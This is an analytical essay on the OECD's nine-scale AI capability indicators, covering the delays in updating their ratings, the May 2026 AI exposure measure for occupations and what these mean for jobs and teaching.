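A system that works only on computers could count as AGI under the definitions of Morris and colleagues or Hendrycks and colleagues, yet fail the OECD's benchmark. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views, uses the nine scales to describe four scenarios. In the fastest, AI reaches level 5 on seven scales and level 4 in manipulation and robotic intelligence. It can do almost any professional task on a computer, but robots still mostly lag behind people unless designed for a particular job. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a variant with level 5 on all nine scales.

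Either usage is defensible as long as readers know which one is meant. The choice matters more when officials use the benchmark to judge danger. The OECD suggests that where level 5 remains out of reach, governments can assess "AGI-level" risks using evidence instead of conjecture. But an AI does not need hands to deceive its operators or help someone plan an attack, so a level 2 rating for physical manipulation offers little reassurance. Morris and colleagues attach different risks to different levels, and warn that a system might learn advanced chemistry before it learns sound ethical reasoning. The nine separate ratings could help officials notice that kind of imbalance, which they would miss if they only checked whether AI had reached level 5 on every scale.

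Level 5 ratings on all nine scales could also lead someone to claim AGI wrongly, because the OECD rates the best system on each scale and the nine ratings could belong to nine different machines. A robot that dresses patients, a program that writes bestsellers and a system that interprets video might each earn a 5, although none could do the others' work. The OECD recognises that developers may find it hard to combine narrow capabilities into one general system, but its proposed benchmark does not require a single system to have them all.

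One reply is that it is unclear where "one system" ends anyway. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them. On that view, a language model that calls planning software can be credited with the plans, but someone still has to test the combination. The robotic intelligence scale comes closest to such a test because it grades how a single machine coordinates its abilities, but even a 5 there would not show that the same machine could write a bestseller. The OECD could solve this problem by requiring one named system to earn all nine 5s.

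### Reading the levels against newer systems

The published ratings stop at November 2024, so anyone judging a later claim has to compare the level descriptions with newer evidence. The placements below rate later systems this way, mostly using evidence from 2025. They are independent of the OECD, whose experts might disagree with them. Developers have released newer models since, so the placements are more likely to be too low than too high.

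The hardest problems do not always belong at the highest level of the problem-solving scale. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and at the world finals of a university programming contest. Most Olympiad problems, though very hard, are already stated in mathematical terms, and the OECD puts problems stated in a field's own terms at level 2. Problems described in everyday language start at level 3.

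Gold-medal performance still matters for level 3. Brittleness in solving problems, rather than difficulty in understanding them, held LLMs back in 2024, and a system that wins Olympiad medals is hard to call brittle, at least in mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of digital work tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders judged AI output as good as or better than human output 47.6% of the time. Those tasks were precisely specified, which makes them easier than most requests from a manager. A 3 now seems easier to defend than a 2, although level 3 also covers predicting people's intentions and making ethical decisions, which neither result measures directly.

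The same benchmark might support a rating of level 4, which includes some professional problems in fields such as medicine and law. Its occupations ranged from industrial engineers to nurses, and the AI output was nearly as good as the work of people in those jobs. But level 4 also requires AI to build rapport, learn from past experience and notice problems in a complex social setting. A precisely specified nursing task doesn't test whether AI can notice problems, because someone has already noticed the problem and decided what to do about it.

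The mismatch is wider on the knowledge, learning and memory scale, where "performing scientific research" is a level 5 task. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems have already autonomously produced better algorithms for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. This work would be considered research if a computer scientist did it.

Yet a system can find a better algorithm and retain nothing from the experience, but the OECD requires learning from experience at level 4 and adapting in real time at level 5. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which suggests that this was still a weakness in 2025. Research also involves choosing which questions to ask, and finding a better algorithm is not evidence that a system can do that. Judged against the full description, the systems of 2025 still belong at level 3. A research funder who saw only that number could badly underestimate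 what AI can contribute.

A rating of 2 in metacognition still looks right for the systems of 2025. Level 3 requires AI to critically evaluate its own knowledge. Hallucinations are a rough sign of how well it does this, because a model that could detect the gaps in its knowledge could decline to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues include hallucinations in their score for retrieving long-term memories, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 4 out of 10 points. Hobbs and colleagues found that hallucinations still made AI substantially less reliable.

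Fewer hallucinations would not be enough for a level 3 rating. A model that refused every question would never hallucinate, and the scale's example for level 3 is a robot working out how to use an unfamiliar door handle. The best system sets the rating, so if one model reached level 3, the rating would mislead a ministry buying a model that had not.

The case for raising AI's ratings on the physical scales is weaker. Hobbs and colleagues compare fields by the length of task that AI can finish more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In their slowest scenario, these lengths double between 2025 and 2030, to three hours for challenging mathematics and three minutes for controlling a simulated robotic arm, which implies that AI could manage about a minute and a half of work with the arm in 2025. Setting a table, a level 3 task in manipulation, usually takes longer.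 The OECD also requires "robust and reliable" performance for a rating, and success in half of all attempts does not meet that condition.

Driving is another case in which AI partly meets an example task but not the full description. The OECD lists high-performance autonomous driving in diverse, changing environments as an example of level 5 robotic intelligence. The same estimates imply that a self-driving car in 2025 could go about an hour and a half without human intervention. But a level 5 robot must also perform many complex tasks, set creative goals and refuse instructions that conflict with the law or morality, while a self-driving car only drives. Both physical scales therefore probably stayed at 2 in 2025.

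### The updates the OECD promised

The OECD planned to settle such questions itself by developing a method for updating the ratings during 2025 and first updating them at the beginning of 2026. *From PISA to AI*, by the OECD team, said that the next edition would rate the reasoning models left out of the first.

The OECD also planned to recruit a panel of experts in 2025 and survey it every month from 2026, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists. The panel would report on capabilities that public benchmarks miss. Other expert groups would study research plans in 2026 to identify likely breakthroughs. A workshop that year would discuss which levels most needed new tests, and work on those tests would begin in 2027.

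By June 2026, the OECD's project page listed no revised ratings, panel results or workshop report. In its call for evidence early that year, the OECD team still described updating the indicators as one of its two priorities for 2026. The other was linking AI capabilities to job tasks, and on this it published a working paper that uses the indicators to measure how exposed occupations are to AI (OECD, 2026). That paper is probably the newest item on the project page, dated 26 May.

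The delay has already affected the OECD's other work. Hobbs and colleagues had help from the indicators' team and considered evidence up to October 2025, including the Olympiad result, but they started from the late-2024 ratings and labelled the gains in their scenarios "change from 2025". In their slowest scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles the best of 2025, and its nine ratings are identical to those of November 2024. Readers cannot tell whether the ratings match because experts would have kept them all the same after another year of progress, or because no one asked the experts to reassess them.

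## Comparing AI with the demands of jobs and teaching

The nine ratings describe AI but not jobs, so on their own they don't show how AI could affect a bookkeeper's or a teacher's work. In the last chapter of its beta report, the OECD proposed working out the level a job requires on each scale and subtracting the level AI has reached, which gives the capability gap. In 2025 the OECD illustrated the idea with one occupation, teaching, and in May 2026 it published a measure covering about 900 occupations.

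### How the mapping works

The job descriptions come from O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks, working conditions and required abilities of about 900 occupations. People who know the work judge which level each occupation or task in a representative sample requires on each scale. AI tools and statistical methods then extend those judgements to the rest of O\*NET and to ESCO, the European classification of skills and occupations. A survey could not cover them all, because the two databases list tens of thousands of tasks.

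Once every task has a required level, analysts can subtract AI's ratings from it, and repeat this when the ratings change. The weak point is using the experts' requirements for a sample to predict those for other jobs, because mistakes in the sample carry over. If the experts set the requirements for primary teachers too high, the predictions for similar jobs will probably be too high as well.

The OECD tried the method on one of the tasks O\*NET lists for teachers, adapting lessons and materials to pupils' different needs and interests.

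| Scale | Level the task requires | AI's rating in November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Teachers need language skills to explain things clearly and adjust feedback to pupils with different skills and cultural backgrounds. They need problem solving to interpret what is happening in a classroom and work out what is stopping a pupil or group from understanding. Social interaction covers building rapport, responding to emotional cues and keeping everyone motivated.

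The OECD calls these judgements tentative, and the two 5s, for language and social interaction, look high. Few teachers could learn any language on the fly, as level 5 in language requires. A teacher needs some of what the level describes, but the method assigns a whole level. The two gaps also overlap, because the OECD cites nuanced communication as a reason for both ratings.

*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review of 19 core studies for the programme that runs the database, raises another problem with expert judgement. Someone who knows a job well may know little about AI, and an AI specialist may know little about the job. Averaging many ratings removes random errors but not ignorance that the raters share.

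The OECD's method avoids much of this difficulty, because job experts judge only the job and AI specialists judge only AI. But the job experts still have to apply scales written with machines in mind. A head teacher, for example, may find it hard to say whether a colleague's social memory is at level 4 or level 5.

### The exposure measure of May 2026

The OECD introduced a database built on this approach at a conference session, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), on 1 April. It published the resulting paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, on 26 May. The paper, a tool for thinking about the next 5 to 10 years, compares AI with each occupation on all nine scales and combines the results into an AI Capability Gap index. A low score means AI is close to what the occupation requires, which the OECD calls high potential exposure.

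InvestmentNews (2026), in *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks*, reported these scores for broad occupational groups:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers scored at or near zero. Chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists, judges and anaesthesiologists were among the occupations furthest from AI.

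The scores appear to be totals across the nine scales. Digital Watch's summary of the paper, *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, refers to a "total gap index". An ordinary average also could not reach 6.4, because the largest possible gap on a five-level scale is 4.

The index therefore seems to differ from the "AI Catch-Up Index" that the OECD sketched in its technical report. Putka and colleagues describe that earlier proposal as scoring an occupation by the average of its gaps, weighted by each capability's importance to the job. The teaching task above would have a total gap of 7 and, with equal weights, an average gap of 2.3.

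If the index is a plain total and uses the November 2024 ratings, the only ones the OECD had published by then, the highest possible score would be 23, from gaps of two levels on each of the four scales where AI had a 3 and three levels on each of the other five. The demands of community and social service work, the group furthest from AI, would exceed AI's ratings by an average of only 0.7 of a level per scale.

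InvestmentNews reported that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, exposure would extend well beyond clerical work. Jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance would become more exposed, as would some in management and the life sciences. On these assumptions, such a small advance has a large effect because there are five mental scales besides social interaction, so a one-level rise on each could take up to five points off an occupation's total. AI had probably already risen one level in problem solving by 2025.

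The teaching example doesn't fully match the new scores. One task in it has a total gap of 7 on three scales, yet education occupations as a group score 5.8 on nine. This may be partly because the US category includes librarians and teaching assistants as well as teachers. The OECD may also have set lower requirements for teachers in 2026 than in its first illustration, which would be a reasonable correction.

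The near-zero scores for clerks are also hard to reconcile with the level descriptions. A billing clerk who phones a customer about a disputed invoice has to hold a dialogue, which the OECD lists as a level 4 language task. If AI was still rated 3 in language, a score of zero is plausible only for the job's core routine tasks.

A total also hides which abilities AI still lacks for a job. Food preparation and sales have almost the same score, but a cook has to handle slippery ingredients in a crowded kitchen, while a salesperson has to work out what a customer wants. Progress in robotics could therefore expose cooks to automation without changing sales work much. The OECD likewise notes that language and reasoning systems threaten some occupations most, while robotics and machine vision matter more for others. A ministry planning retraining would need to know the gap for each of the nine abilities.

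### What a zero gap leaves out

The OECD's index measures potential exposure to current AI. AI's effect on employment also depends on costs, adoption, regulation, how firms organise work, and what society chooses to allow. InvestmentNews went beyond the OECD's claims when it presented the results as a list of the workers facing the most immediate "displacement risk" and said that the time was "now" for much of the clerical workforce.

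Even on technical grounds, a zero gap does not show that any single product could do a job, because the nine ratings belong to different systems. A file clerk's job might call for a language model to read the documents and a robot to fetch them. An employer would have to buy both and get them to work together, and might decide that keeping the clerk is cheaper.

Lower costs can also increase demand for the work. Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, made this argument in a commentary that InvestmentNews reported alongside the OECD's results. He cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that people may use more of a resource when technology makes its use more efficient. In the US payroll report for April 2026, he found that diagnostic imaging centres were hiring to meet rising demand, although many people had expected AI to shrink their workforce. Demand for bookkeepers,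 who are near zero on the OECD's index, had fallen. One month's figures for two lines of work are limited evidence, but they show that demand for workers in jobs exposed to AI can rise as well as fall.

The OECD has also surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries. According to the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, the 2026 results do not point to widespread job losses from AI. Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting staff, although the risk appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and at large employers. An occupational index can't pick up the higher risk to beginners, because a trainee and a veteran in the same occupation have the same score.

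Adoption is similarly uneven. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US survey to find out who uses generative AI at work and for which tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI.

### Why other rankings disagree

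Exposure indices differ widely in which workers they rate as most exposed. The International Labour Organization (ILO) reports in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that older measures of computerisation gave high scores to lower-paid workers in repetitive manual and clerical jobs, while newer measures based on AI's capabilities give higher scores to cognitive, analytical, administrative and managerial work.

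Although the OECD's index is new and based on capabilities, its ranking partly resembles those of older indexes. Production and food preparation come right after office work, and chief executives are at the opposite end.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each index measures. A widely used task-based index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) is based on whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps that test and requires the quality of the work to stay the same. It separates tasks that a general-purpose AI system can speed up directly from those that need extra software or organisational changes.

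The way these tasks are counted greatly affects an occupation's exposure score. Putka and colleagues explain that Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores for each occupation. The strictest counts only the tasks that AI can speed up directly, the middle one also counts tasks that need additional tools at half weight, and the most generous counts those tasks fully. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and AI can speed up three directly and four more with additional tools, the same task ratings produce an exposure of 30%, 50% or 70%.

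The two approaches can easily give similar results for clerks, whose work is mostly routine text and figures, but they differ on teachers. A teacher who asks a chatbot for a reading passage at three levels of difficulty might well halve the time it takes to prepare the lesson, so that part of adapting lessons counts as exposed to AI on the time-saving test. On the OECD's scales, AI falls two or three levels short of what the same task demands, because a chatbot can't notice that a pupil has stopped trying. The time saved is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy software, while the gap matters more in judging whether the school could do without the teacher.

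Managers probably differ for the same reason, since AI can draft much of what an executive writes but cannot take responsibility for a decision. The difference is reversed for food preparation. A language model saves a kitchen worker little time, but the OECD also counts robots.

The OECD's approach can overstate how far AI is from being able to do a job, because a machine may do the work without the abilities a person would use. Putka and colleagues compare this to a calculator, which gets sums right without understanding mathematics. Similarly, a program could choose a pupil's next exercise from a record of past mistakes without needing rapport. An index built on task lists may instead overstate AI's effect on a job, because the lists leave out activities such as mentoring new colleagues, which AI is probably less able to take over.

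All these indices also go out of date. Cohere (2026), an AI company, criticised policy analysts' repeated use of Eloundou and colleagues' scores, which describe particular AI systems and one classification of occupations at one moment. The OECD designed its measure to be updated, but that helps only if it also updates the ratings. O\*NET describes American jobs, so the scores may not suit a country where teachers or nurses have different duties. Digital Watch lists country-level assessments as a possible extension, along with the analysis of individual tasks that the OECD had planned in 2025.

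The OECD itself has done most of the work with the indicators so far, including the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues. The closest a national government has come to using them is the review by Putka and colleagues for the O\*NET programme, which is only a proposal. In June 2026, three weeks after the exposure paper came out, Putka and colleagues still believed that nobody had linked the indicators to occupations at scale.

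Putka and colleagues recommend that the programme consider 16 indices, one of which adapts the OECD's idea. It would use O\*NET's existing knowledge categories and level descriptions to measure whether AI can show the knowledge an occupation requires. Several language models would supply the ratings, because surveying experts on more than 800 occupations is slow and expensive. That would make updates much easier, but a language model may rely on outdated information about what AI can do. Putka and colleagues suggest giving the models a current summary of how AI is used at work, but the ratings would then depend heavily on who writes the summary.

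### What teachers do and what pupils learn

The OECD wants education ministries to use the mapping to consider two questions. The first is how teachers' work might change if AI can do a substantial part of it. For example, if AI could reliably give instruction and feedback, teachers might spend more time mentoring, motivating and dealing with difficult relationships in the classroom.

A teacher's tasks differ so much that a single score for the occupation is little help. Scoring essays is a level 3 task in language, so marking has roughly no gap on that scale. Adapting a lesson has a gap of two levels in language and three in social interaction. A school could therefore use AI for some of the marking long before AI could teach a class. But doing so may be unwise, since some teachers learn what their pupils have misunderstood by marking their work.

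AI may also affect what pupils should learn. Schools choose their goals partly based on what people will do as adults, at work and elsewhere. The OECD reasons that if AI takes over many of those tasks, some goals may become less relevant and others, such as creativity or ethical judgement, more important. However, its ratings do not show that creativity is especially hard for AI, which was rated 3 for creativity and only 2 for both social interaction and metacognition, although levels on different scales are not strictly comparable.

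Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a child who starts school at six in 2026 will finish in about 2038, beyond the 5 to 10 years that the exposure measure covers. Today's gaps are a better guide for retraining adults than for designing that child's whole education.

A small gap between what AI can do and what a subject demands is also not enough reason to drop the subject. One example is writing, which the OECD chose as the case study for a working paper in November 2025. An office may only need the finished report, but a school also sets essays so that pupils learn to put an argument in order, and they still have to do that learning themselves even if an AI writes better essays.

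The OECD accepts that such choices depend on values, so its indicators can't settle them. It proposes discussing them using vignettes, which are short written scenarios of how people and AI might share a job. People from the occupation would consider whether society wants AI to do a task at all, whether a system that can do it exists or is on the way, and what would have to change for people to work alongside it. Industry, training providers and AI experts would then check the scenarios.

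The vignette in the beta report describes a pandemic in a world where AI has reached the middle of the problem-solving scale. An AI system spots an outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease, coordinates experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and then proposes a treatment. People test the most promising ideas in mice, direct the public response and handle the ethical issues it raises. Within days, there are thousands of doses of a vaccine.

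The story, which the OECD adapted from a 2019 research roadmap, is a poor guide to what the middle of the scale means because its AI does original scientific research, a level 5 task on the knowledge, learning and memory scale. The OECD has also promised vignettes about teaching. A scene about marking, or about a pupil who has stopped listening, would be easier for teachers to judge because they could compare it with their own classrooms.
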